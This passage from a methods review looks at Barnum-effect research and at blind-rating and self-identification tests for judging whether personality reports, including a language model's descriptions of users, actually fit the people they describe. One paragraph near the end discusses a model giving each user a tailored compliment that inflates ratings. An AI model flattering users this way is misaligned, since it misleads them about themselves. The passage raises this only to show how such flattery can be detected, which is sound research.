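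Neither source nor favorability had a significant effect on the average of the two ratings. The F statistics were 0.12 and 0.67, and chance alone tends to produce values around 1. But the 35 students were split among six combinations, about six in each, so only a very large effect could have been detected. Rutledge also did not test an unfavorable version. Forer's sketch was already moderately favorable, so ratings may have had little room to rise. The experiment therefore does not contradict the studies that compared praise with criticism.

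The students' general confidence in assessment did predict their ratings. Rutledge averaged each student's confidence in the three sources and split the class at the median. The more confident half rated the sketch 85.9% accurate and the less confident half 72.2%. The experiment did not manipulate this confidence, so the gap may mean only that some people give high scores to everything.

Attitudes to computers in 1984 are a poor guide to attitudes to AI now, and recent findings on AI labels are mixed. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes earlier work in which people thought the same system more complex and competent when researchers called it "AI" rather than "computer". In some uses, the label also reduced trust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a British experiment in which labeling an online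 article as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy, but the earlier studies it reviews disagree.

People also respond to the source of feedback about themselves, though the source does not always change the outcome. Before a trial of online therapy for social anxiety, 349 people rated the treatment's credibility at 35.0 when they imagined feedback from a human and 30.0 when they imagined it from AI. Yet *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* reports comparable symptom outcomes, whichever source participants had or believed they had. In *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, the disclosed source of feedback on a mistake at work affected eight of nine reactions, including motivation and willingness to correct the mistake, but perceived accuracy was not one of the nine.

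### Is it irrational to accept a true statement?

The psychologist Layne, who published several studies of the Barnum effect between 1978 and 1980, objected to treating acceptance as gullibility, as did Dickson and Kelly. In Layne's studies, people's accuracy ratings of personality descriptions were related to their actual traits, so they may often have been right to agree.

The objection is right about much of what readers do, but it does not make acceptance ratings a better test of a report. Readers can correctly accept a sketch like Forer's even though it does not distinguish them from other people.

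The truth of a description explains only part of why people accept it. Poškus points out that in Layne's own 1978 study, people agreed with statements more readily when they read them as feedback than as questionnaire items. Poškus therefore divides acceptance into an objective part, which depends on the reader's real traits, and a subjective part, and uses the name "Barnum effect" only for the subjective part.

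A researcher can separate the effect of a statement's content from the effect of its presentation by showing the same statements to two randomly chosen groups, as plain questionnaire items to one and as the result of a personality assessment to the other. If 70% of the first group say that a statement is true of them and 82% of the second accept it, the presentation has added 12 percentage points. The 70% may include some wishful thinking, but both groups should be equally prone to that.

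Poškus used a statistical method instead. After rating the whole page, the students rated each of its five statements. In the group with the favorable page, these ratings correlated with the students' questionnaire scores at .57 for conscientiousness and .53 for extraversion, but only .28 for agreeableness and .20 for openness. More conscientious students also gave the whole page higher ratings, with a correlation of .46, but this fell to .10 once Poškus held the ratings of the single statements constant. Conscientious students had apparently rated the page highly mostly because its statements were truer of them, as Layne would have predicted.

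Poškus treats what remains after this adjustment as the Barnum effect proper and argues that it is related to personality. The evidence for this relationship is weak. Of 140 correlations, covering 35 traits and narrower facets in each of four groups, five were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about seven. The adjustment may also remove too much. The students rated the single statements on a page with their own name at the top, so those ratings probably contain some of the presentation effect Poškus wanted to isolate.

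### Fictitious predictions attributed to AI

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct recent experiment on AI as a source, reported in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* They recruited 300 people through Prolific, an online panel, and analyzed the 238 who finished and passed attention checks. Participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test modeled on the Myers-Briggs, and played an investment game in which they divided $10,000 of virtual money among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds.

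The researchers told participants they would receive personalized predictions of their future investing from astrology, personality psychology and AI. They had actually written the texts in advance and used ChatGPT only to vary the wording. No model analyzed the participants' answers or their play.

Everyone read one prediction from each source, in random order. Half the participants, chosen at random, received favorable predictions, which described them as rational investors in control of their emotions and forecast above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Within each half, the three predictions had different opening sentences but made the same claims. The astrological one began with the Moon approaching Saturn, and the AI one with the participant's "clicks, likes, and digital whispers".

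Participants rated each prediction on eight statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two statements measured each of four qualities:

- **Validity:** whether the prediction was convincing and accurate.
- **Personalization:** whether participants could identify with it and whether it described them very well.
- **Reliability:** whether its source was reliable and whether they trusted that source.
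- **Usefulness:** whether it was helpful and would be useful for future decisions.

The personalization scale is really another acceptance rating, since neither of its statements asks whether the prediction would fit other people equally well. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis on the same participants, gives the mean ratings across all three sources:

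| Scale | Favorable predictions | Unfavorable predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Personalization | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 |

Favorability had a large effect on every scale, and its effect on validity did not differ significantly between the three sources. Lee also expresses the statistically adjusted differences as increases of 36% for validity, 42% for personalization, 27% for reliability and 22% for usefulness. The differences in points are a better guide, because the percentages depend on the number at which the scale starts. If the same seven answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the increase in validity would be 48%.

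Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the fictitious predictions convincing, but this describes only the half who received favorable ones. Participants who received unfavorable predictions gave average ratings below 4, the middle of the scale, on all four measures. The validity rating of 5.10 that the researchers emphasize is an estimate for one reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who read a favorable prediction from AI.

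The stated source of a prediction affected ratings less than its favorability did. Compared with the AI predictions, participants rated the astrological ones 0.66 points lower for validity and the personality ones about the same. The label may not account for the whole astrology gap, because some readers may have disliked the sentence about the Moon and Saturn.

People who believed the astrological and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI prediction, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a kind of superstition about AI. A simpler explanation is that each participant read the same claim three times, so a person who really was a careful investor had good reason to accept all three favorable versions. The participants had just played ten rounds of an investment game, and their choices might have shown who was impulsive, but the analysis did not include those choices. The experiment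 therefore can't separate rational acceptance, in Layne's sense, from the effects of presentation.

Belief in the paranormal predicted acceptance of the AI predictions. People who scored one standard deviation higher on that scale rated the predictions about 0.4 points more valid on average, a third of the effect of favorability. More analytical thinkers were not significantly more skeptical.

Pataranutaporn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Validation Effect in LLMs*, present the favorability result as a finding about language models. The paper has the same sample size and the same four percentages as the thesis, so it does not count as a second experiment. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021) had already reported four experiments with a similar deception. Every participant received the same vague personality report from a fictitious algorithm, and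 the mean accuracy rating was 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9. No participants were told that the report came from a human, so that figure does not show how much attributing it to an algorithm affected the ratings.

### What to hold constant when testing a language model

Favorability is the most important feature to equalize when comparing a language model's description of a user with a bogus report, because it has the best-supported effect on acceptance and chatbots can easily vary it. Two studies in Dickson and Kelly's review found that people's acceptance of an unfavorable statement depended on the tone of the sketch around it. The two texts should therefore have a similar mix of favorable and unfavorable statements, as well as the same overall tone. To check this, independent judges who don't know which text is genuine should rate the favorability of each statement.

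The statements in the two texts also need similar base rates. Otherwise, people could rate a bogus report full of common traits as more accurate than a genuine one that describes less common traits. Researchers can estimate base rates by giving the statements to a separate sample as questionnaire items, with no suggestion that they are feedback.

Both texts should make the same claim to be personal and name the same source. If only one uses the person's name or mentions past conversations, the comparison partly measures the "for you" effect. The source's average effect is small, but a prestigious source may make people more willing to accept unfavorable statements in particular. The texts should also be about the same length, because Sundberg noticed that people tended to accept shorter sketches.

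An accurate report on an unusually anxious person will be less favorable than most. The bogus report matched to it should be equally unfavorable, but about different traits. Matching the two by rewriting the accurate report in a neutral tone would remove some of the information under test.

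## Blind ratings of genuine and bogus reports

Accuracy ratings are more informative when each rater judges both a genuine and a bogus report without knowing which is which, as Moreland proposed. If raters call 80% of the genuine reports and 75% of the bogus ones accurate, the genuine reports contain little that is specific to their subjects.

In a blind rating study, a researcher collects data on a group of people and has the software write a report on each of them. The researcher pairs each report with a bogus one, such as the software's report on another member of the group. The researcher then removes names, ages and anything else that would give the bogus report away, prints both in the same format and puts them in random order. The subject, or someone who knows the subject well, rates both. The evidence is the average rating of the genuine reports minus the average rating of the bogus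 ones.

Subtraction cancels anything a rater does to both reports alike. A generous rater who adds a point to everything adds it to both, so the difference stays the same. Subtraction also solves part of the problem with Lachar's rule for paragraphs that the rater could not check. Suppose a rater can check a share *k* of the paragraphs in each report, and finds a share *a* of those accurate in the genuine report and a share *b* in the bogus one. The unchecked paragraphs add 1 − *k* to both scores, so the difference between the scores is

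*k*(*a* − *b*).

If *a* is 0.7, *b* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.2, the two reports score 94% and 88%. The rater's ignorance no longer makes a bad report look good, but it shrinks a real difference of 30 points to 6. Raters who barely know the subject can therefore still make an informative report look generic.

Having the same person rate both reports also greatly reduces the number of raters needed. If people's ratings of the two reports have a correlation of 0.5, this paired design needs only a quarter as many people as one in which half the raters see a genuine report and half see a bogus one. However, raters who see both reports may guess the purpose of the study and try to identify the bogus one.

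### Students rating reports on themselves

For a 1972 paper called "P. T. Barnum Explores the Computer", John O'Dell had participants take a personality inventory on paper. According to Dickson and Kelly, he then gave them either genuine or bogus interpretations, all as computer printouts, so participants could not tell from the format which were genuine.

It is hard for a genuine report to outscore a Barnum text when raters are asked only about accuracy. In 1984 Harris and Greene gave students a Barnum description, a genuine one based on the California Psychological Inventory, or one based on the reverse of their scores. The students rated the Barnum description as significantly more accurate than the other two, but also as less individual. A researcher who had asked only about accuracy could have concluded that the inventory described students less well than a generic text did.

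Training may help readers tell genuine reports from bogus ones. In a 1976 study by Schroeder and Lesyk, first-year psychology students found a fake Barnum sketch as informative and useful as a genuine one based on the MMPI. Clinical psychology students rated the genuine statements significantly higher on both measures. Most people who read a chatbot's description of themselves lack clinical training, as the first-year students did.

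In *Computer assessment of personality*, Standing and Keays (1986) used other participants' results as spurious descriptions, instead of Barnum texts. Their 64 participants marked which of 66 traits they had. Three weeks later, each participant received one of four descriptions: their own trait list, someone else's trait list, a computerized profile derived from their own traits, or a profile derived from someone else's. They rated how well it described them on three seven-point scales. The spurious descriptions scored as high as the genuine ones. Standing and Keays attributed this to general gullibility, since the computerized profiles scored no higher than plain lists of traits.

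The result for the trait lists suggests another explanation, that the ratings were too crude to show whether the computer profile was any good. A participant's own list contained their own answers from three weeks earlier, so adequate ratings should have shown that it fitted better than a stranger's. If a share *p* of people claim a trait, two people chosen at random will give the same answer about it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 68% for a trait that four people in five claim. But people should agree with their own earlier answers much more often than that. The sample was also small. If half the participants received genuine descriptions, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

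Catherine Green's 1982 comparison of three report systems had a much more favorable result. Two of the systems interpreted the MMPI, and the third interpreted the Millon Clinical Multiaxial Inventory, a test based on Theodore Millon's theory of personality styles. In the main study, 23 raters judged 250 reports on 19 questions, without bogus reports for comparison. Green added a separate check with 32 graduate students in clinical psychology. Each student answered Millon's test twice, pretending to be two different types of patient, and then rated two reports. One was based on one of the student's own answer sheets, and the other was chosen at random without the student's knowledge. Students rated the genuine reports good or excellent more than three times as often as the random ones.

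Moreland credited Green with the first deliberate attempt to deal with base-rate accuracy, but thought the genuine reports were too easy to recognize. The students knew Millon's theory well and probably acted out textbook cases, which are rare in clinics. They also knew how they had answered the test, whereas clinicians usually judge reports based on someone else's answers. A student who had pretended to be suspicious and aloof only had to find the report that described such a person. Moreland therefore regarded Green's result as a lower limit on how much base-rate accuracy contributes to ratings, since the bogus reports would probably have done better with real patients.

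The ratio is also hard to interpret by itself. A ratio of three to one could mean that students rated 90% of the genuine reports and 30% of the random ones good or excellent, or 30% and 10%. The difference is 60 percentage points in the first case and 20 in the second.

### Clinicians rating reports on their patients

Moreland and Onstad tested Butcher's Minnesota Report by having seven psychologists and a psychiatrist rate 86 pairs of reports. In each pair, one report came from the patient's own test profile and the other from a similar profile. The clinicians believed that one report had been prepared in the usual way and the other was "experimental", but did not know which was which. They judged each section of both reports, and the table gives the share of sections they called accurate.

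| Section of the report | Genuine | Bogus | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of the test answers | 90% | 79% | 11 |
| Symptoms | 74% | 43% | 31 |
| Relations with other people | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Stability of behavior | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| Diagnosis | 82% | 48% | 34 |
| Treatment | 76% | 53% | 23 |

Overall, the clinicians called 82% of the genuine sections and 60% of the bogus ones accurate. So the reports contained information about individual patients, but most of the clinicians' agreement with them did not depend on having the right patient's report.

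The bogus reports also change the ranking of the sections. In the genuine reports, clinicians rated the section on symptoms the least accurate and the section on stability of behavior among the most accurate. But they also called the stability section accurate in three quarters of the bogus reports, and the difference between genuine and bogus reports was only half as large for stability as for symptoms. The stability section was often right partly because its statements would often have been right about another patient. A developer who had only the ratings of the genuine reports might have rewritten the symptom section and left the rest alone.

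These percentages exclude sections that a clinician did not rate as either accurate or inaccurate, which could affect the comparison. For stability of behavior, clinicians gave a verdict on 72 of the genuine reports and 79 of the bogus ones. If all the missing verdicts counted as "inaccurate", the difference for stability would fall from 15 points to 7, while the difference for symptoms would stay at 31, so the finding for symptoms is much more secure.

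All six differences were statistically significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. But only eight clinicians did the ratings, averaging about 11 pairs each. Ratings by the same clinician are not fully independent, so the results are less certain than if 86 clinicians had each rated one pair.

The similar profiles made it harder for the genuine reports to score above the bogus ones. Two patients with similar scores are likely to share some problems, and the software will often print some of the same sentences for both. A sentence in both reports cannot add to the difference, however unusual or accurate it is. Suppose 60% of the sentences are the same, and the rest are accurate 80% of the time in the genuine report and 30% in the bogus one. The overall difference is then only 0.4 × 50, or 20 points. A closer match would shrink it, and an identical profile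 would reduce it to zero for any system that follows fixed rules. The 22-point difference therefore probably understates how much better a Minnesota Report describes its own subject than a randomly chosen patient.

Moreland's employer, National Computer Systems, sold computer interpretations of psychological tests, including Millon's. He therefore had a commercial interest in a good result, but because the ratings were blind, he had less room to influence it than the developers of earlier systems had. Using similar profiles also made a good result harder to get.

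Computer reports based on the Rorschach inkblot test did worse. In *The Barnum Effect in a Computerized Rorschach Interpretation System*, Prince and Guastello (1990) tested the commercial program based on John Exner's scoring method. Four psychiatrists rated the accuracy of a genuine and a bogus report for each of their patients, 12 outpatients in total. The analysis adjusted for the number of statements in each report so that longer reports would have no advantage.

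Prince and Guastello found that the Rorschach program had only 5% discriminating power for any one patient, and that 60% of its statements described typical outpatients. If the two percentages are on the same scale, the psychiatrists would have judged about 65% of a genuine report accurate. A customer who had never seen a bogus report might have been satisfied with that figure. Twelve patients are too few to distinguish 5% from zero or from 15% with any confidence. The study also can't show that the program was worse than the Minnesota Report, because the two were tested with different patients, raters and rating methods.

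*Relative User Ratings Of MMPI-2 Computer-Based Test Interpretations* (Williams and Weed, 2004) is the largest comparison of competing products and covered all eight commercial systems for the revised edition of the MMPI. In the study, 41 clinicians rated 257 reports on ten dimensions. Clinicians were randomly given either a genuine report on a client or a report generated from the modal (most common) profile for their type of practice. No clinician compared two reports on the same client, so they could not spot a bogus report by comparing it with a genuine one. But there were only about 16 rated reports for each combination of system and report type.

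Genuine reports from every system received substantially higher ratings than the modal ones. This is good evidence, because a report on the most common kind of patient is likely to fit many patients fairly well. The two kinds of report differed most in how accurate they seemed and how far they confirmed the clinician's opinion. Confirmation by an independent test can be useful, but it also means the reports did best at matching what clinicians already believed. Clinicians can only confirm a report on points they have already noticed, so it will always be hard to measure whether a report is informative by asking them to rate it.

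Williams and Weed also ranked the systems, and the report from Automated Assessment Associates received the highest overall ratings. A clinic choosing a system should pay more attention to how far each product's genuine reports outscored its modal ones, because the product with the best prose could have the highest ratings for both kinds of report.

### Which bogus report to use

Whether a genuine report scores higher than a bogus one depends on the kind of bogus report. If 70% of the genuine report's statements are true of its subject, it will score 20 points below a Barnum text whose statements are true of 90% of people, and 25 points above a random patient's report that happens to be 45% accurate for the same subject. Both results are valid, but the first compares the report with generic statements and the second compares it with statements written about someone else.

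A universal Barnum text shows how highly people will rate something that contains no information about them. This makes it a useful warning about acceptance ratings but an unfair test of a report. Someone also has to write it, so its style may differ from the report's, and raters may prefer whichever text is better written.

A bogus report written for a random other person matches the genuine report in style, because the same software wrote both. It also best fits the definition of discriminating accuracy. If everyone in a sample rates their own report and another member's, the average accuracy rating of the bogus reports estimates base-rate accuracy, and the difference between that and the average for the genuine reports estimates discriminating accuracy.

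Researchers can also shuffle the reports so that each one serves once as a genuine report and once as a bogus one. The two sets then contain the same texts, so their average length, favorability and writing quality are equal, and any difference in average ratings must come from which person received which report. No other choice of bogus report provides this balance automatically. Individual pairs can still be unequal, since an anxious person may receive a gloomy genuine report and a cheerful bogus one, but these differences average out across the sample.

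A typical member's report is usually harder to beat than a random member's. If 80% of a population have a trait, a report that always mentions it will be right for 80% of people. The report of a random member will mention it only if that member has it, and will match a second random member only 68% of the time, by the same formula as for the trait lists. In general, for a trait that a share *p* of people have, where *p* is at least one half, the typical report's advantage is

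*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*).

The advantage is zero when half of people or all of them have the trait, and largest, at 12.5 points, when three quarters do. A system that beats the typical report, as Halbower's cookbook did, gives its readers more than a good description of the population would.

A similar person's report is the right bogus report for testing whether a system can make fine distinctions, but the result is meaningful only if the researcher reports how similar the two people were. A reversed profile, like the one Harris and Greene used, makes the test too easy. Reversing a T-score of 70 gives 30, which is twice as far from the truth as the population average of 50, while a score of 51 would barely change. A genuine report may therefore beat its reverse only because it puts people with extreme scores on the correct side of average.

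If the bogus report is as favorable as the genuine one, raters can't prefer the genuine one just because it is kinder. The researcher can select such a report from those written about other people. But people with equally favorable reports may also resemble one another in other ways, so a matched report will tend to describe the subject more accurately than one chosen at random.

The same five choices are available for a language model's description of a user.

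| Bogus report | What it means if the genuine report wins | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Barnum text | Readers prefer specific statements to safe ones | One fixed text of common traits, rewritten in the model's style |
| Typical member's report | The genuine report adds something to a description of the population | A description based on averages for the service's users, or one written with no user history |
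| Random person's report | The report fits its subject better than it fits other people | The same model's description of another user |
| Similar person's report | The system can tell apart people who are much alike | A description of a user with the same job and similar conversations |
| Report matched for favorability | The preference is not just for the kinder text | An equally favorable description of another user |

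A chatbot can write a fluent description of a user it has no information about, whereas an MMPI program without an answer sheet has no scores to interpret. To get such a description, the researcher starts a conversation with memory switched off and gives the same instructions as for the genuine one. If the model calls this unknown user curious and thoughtful, those words mean little when they appear in a genuine description. Several such texts would be better than one, because the same instructions can produce different descriptions.

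This control has two weaknesses. First, a well-behaved model may respond that it has no information about the user, which would reveal which text is bogus, so the instructions have to require a description. Second, the model's description of a typical user may be inaccurate, so a genuine description could be rated higher than the bogus one without containing much about the individual. A researcher can make the test harder by giving the model a few facts from a form for the bogus description, such as the user's age, occupation and country. The difference in ratings then shows how much the conversations added to what the model would write about any 30-year-old nurse in Canada, for example.

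### Moreland's recommendations

Moreland set out 13 recommendations for studies in which readers rate computer reports. In shortened form, researchers should:

1. use raters who have experience with the report system;
2. use raters who have experience with the ratings they will make;
3. choose raters who are representative of the reports' real readers;
4. choose test takers who are representative of those in practice;
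5. have raters judge each statement against the right period, so that acute symptoms, for example, are compared only with that phase of the illness;
6. have each rater judge a genuine and a bogus report from the same system, without knowing which is which;
7. measure agreement between raters who have the same information about the person;
8. measure whether a rater gives the same ratings again after a short time;
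9. measure whether the reports themselves are stable over time;
10. let raters mark contradictions;
11. let raters mark useless statements;
12. let raters point out important omissions, and have expert test interpreters decide what the report should have included;
13. assess separately each part of a statement that comes from a different rule.

Moreland allowed an exception to the first three. People who know the test taker well, or the test takers themselves, could rate plain-language reports based on tests of normal personality. Most chatbot descriptions of users would qualify for this exception. A friend or partner may be a better rater than the user, because they have not read the user's conversations and so cannot recognize a sentence merely because the user wrote something like it.

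The fifth recommendation matters more for a stored profile than for a test taken on a single day. A model may describe a user as anxious about finding work because of conversations from a period of unemployment that ended months ago. Raters need to know whether to judge the description against the user's life then or now. A developer may want both ratings, to distinguish descriptions that are out of date from those that were never accurate.

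The blind comparison does not detect omissions. Raters judge the accuracy only of what a report contains, so leaving out a user's bad temper does not lower the report's rating or change the difference between genuine and bogus reports. For a system that avoids unwelcome subjects, the twelfth recommendation may be as important as the sixth.

### Running the comparison with a language model

Recent studies have each used only half of the design. Matšenas and colleagues at the University of Tartu collected ratings only of genuine assessments, and Lee and colleagues collected ratings only of bogus ones.

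The Tartu study could easily have asked each of its 33 participants to also rate the scores that the model gave another participant, presented as the result of a second scoring method. A paired comparison of that size can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. If participants had also rated the other person's scores at about 4 out of 5, their high ratings of their own scores would have been no evidence for the method.

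Written descriptions are harder to test than scores because they can contain facts that identify the user. If the nurse's genuine description mentions nursing and the bogus one mentions software, she will know at once which is hers and may rate it higher on every item. The difference in ratings would then show that the model had kept track of her job. Green's students had a similar advantage because they knew what they had put on the answer sheet.

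Both descriptions should contain the same disclosed facts and differ only in their inferences. If a nurse had told the model about an exam and her poor sleep, both would mention her job, the exam and the poor sleep. The genuine one would add the model's conclusions about her character from her conversations, and the bogus one would add its conclusions about another nurse. She would rate the inferences separately from the facts. If she preferred the inferences about her, the model would have done more than repeat what she told it. The facts stay in both texts because some inferences make little sense without them, although leaving the facts out would be simpler.

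Using descriptions of real users as bogus reports also poses a greater privacy risk than using old MMPI reports did. A sentence about a quarrel with a sister can reveal something private even without a name. Researchers should therefore recruit volunteers who agree to exchange descriptions, and check each text before a stranger reads it.

Blind ratings correct for flattery that every user receives, but not for flattery tailored to the individual. If a model tells every user that they are unusually perceptive, the compliment appears in both the genuine and the bogus description, and subtracting one rating from the other removes its effect. If the model instead tells the nurse that she is exceptionally good with patients and tells a programmer that his code is exceptionally elegant, each will probably accept their own compliment and reject the other's. The genuine descriptions will then get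 higher ratings even if both people are average at their jobs. A bogus description that praised another aspect of the nurse's work equally strongly would make the comparison fairer, but it still would not show whether she is exceptionally good with patients.

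## Tests in which people pick out their own report

In an identification test, someone must pick the genuine report from a set that includes bogus ones. This is the equivalent of the lineup in Butcher's comparison with police work. A generous reader has no advantage, because they can't approve of every report, and statements that appear in all the reports don't help anyone choose.

### How many correct choices are enough

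A person who guesses among *k* reports has one chance in *k* of being right. If *n* people guess independently, the number of correct choices follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of getting at least *x* of them is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) (1/k)^i (1 − 1/k)^(n − i), summed from i = x to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*.

Suppose 60 users each choose among four descriptions. Guessing would give 15 correct choices on average, and the probability of guessing 22 or more correctly is about 0.03. A result of 22 is therefore significant at the usual 5% level, and 21 is just short. The 1% level requires 24.

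A significant result can still mean that few people recognized themselves. If a share *r* of people recognize their report and the rest guess, the expected share of correct choices is *h* = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*, and therefore

*r* = (*kh* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

For 22 correct choices out of 60, *r* is 0.16, which means that about nine users recognized their description and the other 51 guessed, about a dozen of them correctly. Researchers should publish *r* along with the significance level, since *r* also allows comparisons between studies that used different numbers of reports.

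Using more reports makes the test more sensitive. With only two, 37 of the 60 users would have to choose correctly, which corresponds to 14 people, instead of nine, recognizing themselves. But each extra report adds reading, and tired readers may start to guess.

### Questionnaire reports that people recognized

Fletcher, Taylor and Glanfield (1996), in *Acceptance of Personality Questionnaire Feedback*, gave 83 people the 16PF, a questionnaire that measures 16 personality traits. Each person then tried to pick their own report out of four, and they succeeded more often than chance. With 83 people, 28 correct choices (34%) would have been enough for statistical significance. That many would be expected if about one person in nine recognized their report and the rest guessed. Women chose correctly more often than men, as did people who scored higher on traits related to self-perception. The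 researchers also led half the participants to believe that a computer had interpreted their answers and half that a human expert had, and participants had no more confidence in the computer than in the expert.

In *Science versus the Stars*, Wyman and Vyse (2008) gave 52 college students two identification tests. In the first, each student chose between a real and a bogus summary of their results on the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a questionnaire on the Big Five traits. In the second, they chose between a real and a bogus astrological summary, which a computer had generated from a birth chart. The students identified their questionnaire summaries more often than chance, but not their astrological ones. Their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both. A researcher with only the ratings might have concluded that both astrology and the questionnaire worked.

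The two tasks were not equally hard, however. In a critique also titled *Science versus the Stars*, the astrologer Robert Currey points out that the astrological summaries contained 29 separate statements, while the questionnaire summaries covered only five traits. According to Currey, 55% of the students who preferred one of the astrological summaries chose the real one, which was not statistically significant. The study was too small to detect a true rate of 55% with reasonable reliability, which would take about 600 people.

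Currey has an obvious interest in defending astrology, but makes a good objection to the questionnaire result. Like Green's students, the participants could have picked the right report because it echoed their own answers.

Language models can produce the same kind of echo. In an experiment reported in *The Personality Trap* (2026), models wrote descriptions of fictional people from answers to a personality questionnaire. One model wrote that Alex "rarely stays in the background during social occasions". The question on the questionnaire was "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?" Anyone who had answered that question could recognize the sentence.

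### When people fail to recognize a valid report

Shawn Carlson, a physicist in Berkeley, tested whether people could recognize astrologers' descriptions of them, and whether they could recognize their own conventional personality profiles. In *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), which *Nature* published in 1985, he used the California Psychological Inventory (CPI), a test with 480 true-or-false questions and 18 scales. Participants received three CPI profiles, their own and two strangers', as graphs with a guide to what high and low scores meant.

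Of 56 people, 25 picked their own profile, compared with about 19 expected from guessing. The probability of doing at least that well by luck is 0.051. Carlson had set the passing mark in advance at 2.5 standard deviations above chance, or 28 correct choices, so the participants failed.

A control group received the same sets of profiles, none of which were their own. They picked the profile of the participant they had been matched with in 21 of 50 cases (42%), compared with 45% for people choosing their own. Both figures may be above the third expected from guessing by luck, or because some profiles were more appealing than others. Either way, the 45% is very weak evidence that people recognized themselves.

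In the astrological test, 28 of 83 people picked their own description, almost exactly a third. Carlson drew no conclusion about astrology from this, because the participants had not recognized their CPI profiles either. He suggested that they might have had trouble reading the graphs, or might have avoided a profile that showed traits they didn't want to admit to. He also suggested that the CPI may not measure the traits by which people know themselves, or that people may be unable to recognize accurate descriptions of themselves at all.

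The small sample is another possible reason. Carlson had planned for 128 participants so that the 50% success rate the astrologers had predicted for their own descriptions would be four standard deviations above chance. With only 56, people who could pick their own CPI profile half the time would have made at least 28 correct choices in only about 55% of experiments.

Harrison Gough, who wrote the CPI, searched the literature for Carlson and found no experiment in which people had recognized accurate descriptions of themselves, but he missed one that used the CPI. Dickson and Kelly report that in 1979 Greene, Harris and Macon asked students to choose between their actual CPI profile and its reverse. Final-year and graduate students could reliably pick the real one, but second-year students could not. In a second experiment, second-year students could too, and they were even better at recognizing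 their results on a test of abilities such as verbal and numerical reasoning.

The researchers blamed the earlier failure on its small sample of 17 people. With two profiles to choose from, 13 of the 17 would have had to pick their own for the result to be statistically significant. If the true success rate was 65%, a sample that small would reach significance less than a quarter of the time. The reversed profiles also made the task easier than Carlson's, at least for students with extreme scores.

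Employees can also tell when a description is the opposite of what they said about themselves. In *Gullibility and psychometrics*, Hunt and Biggs (2011) asked 26 employees to rate their agreement with feedback on 16 traits, after reversing the high and low scores for some. Agreement differed significantly between correct and reversed descriptions for 15 of the traits.

People may even fail to recognize their own words. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) describes a test in which 19 Twitter users judged whether they would have written each of 22 tweets. Language models had written 20 of them in the user's style, and two were the user's own, but the instructions described all 22 as AI-generated. The researchers used the real tweets as an attention check and excluded seven participants who did not rate them as probably or definitely theirs. Some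 of the seven may have been careless, but others may have been misled by the instructions or found that an old tweet no longer sounded like them. Excluding them leaves a group that is unusually good at recognizing their own writing or unusually willing to say yes.

A failed identification test counts against a report only if the same people can pick out a report that is known to be good. A study of a language model could have each user try to pick out their own description from a set written by the model, and their own profile from a set of ordinary questionnaire profiles. If users recognize their profile but not their description, the problem is probably the description. If they recognize neither, the test provides very little evidence. The comparison is imperfect because users who remember their questionnaire answers can pick out their profile more easily.

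Users may also reject an accurate description because it is unwelcome. A user whom the model correctly describes as impatient may pick a kinder description of someone else. Sundberg noticed something similar in 1955, when women, but not men, tended to prefer a fake interpretation to their real MMPI results. The descriptions users choose from should therefore be about equally favorable, as in blind ratings.

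### Clues that give the genuine report away

Facts that users disclosed can give away the genuine report in an identification test, just as they can in blind ratings. If a program inserted each user's job and city into the same horoscope, users could pick out their own nearly 100% of the time. A user's phrasing can be just as revealing. If a nurse told the chatbot that she was "running on fumes" and her description repeats the phrase, she will recognize it at once.

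The astrologers could have given similar clues, so Carlson took great care to prevent them. He removed the place and time of birth from the charts before the astrologers interpreted them. The astrologers could not mention the participant's age or any feature of the chart, such as the sun's position, and had to write under fixed headings. Because people may know what newspapers say about their star sign, he also matched each participant with a control who had the same sign, so that this knowledge would help both groups if it helped people choose.

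Researchers can likewise remove facts that users disclosed from a language model's descriptions of them, but removing all of them is hard. For example, "You stay calm at four in the morning when others panic" doesn't mention that the user is a nurse, but it still suggests night shifts.

Carlson's control group suggests a way to measure what remains. The researcher gives strangers a list of the facts the nurse disclosed, without her conversations, and asks them to pick her description from the same four. If strangers succeed 40% of the time and users 45%, most of the users' success could have come from the facts. Strangers may also rely on stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse is caring. That is also useful to know, because a model that infers kindness from a job title isn't using the conversations as evidence of it.

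Another remedy is to take the bogus descriptions from users who disclosed the same facts. The nurse would then choose among descriptions of four nurses who are all studying for an exam and sleeping badly. Such users are hard to find. If one user in 200 is a nurse, one in 20 is studying for an exam and one in four sleeps badly, and these facts are unrelated, only one user in 16,000 fits. A company with a billion users could find plenty, but a university with 60 volunteers would have to match on the job alone. Closer matches also make it harder for a good description to pass the test, as they do with blind ratings.

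An acquaintance of the user could pick out her description instead. Acquaintances won't recognize her phrasing, and they may accept an unflattering truth that she would reject. But a friend knows where she works, so the researcher still has to remove such facts or match them across the descriptions. A colleague may know only how she behaves at work. The user also has to be willing to let the acquaintance read the description.

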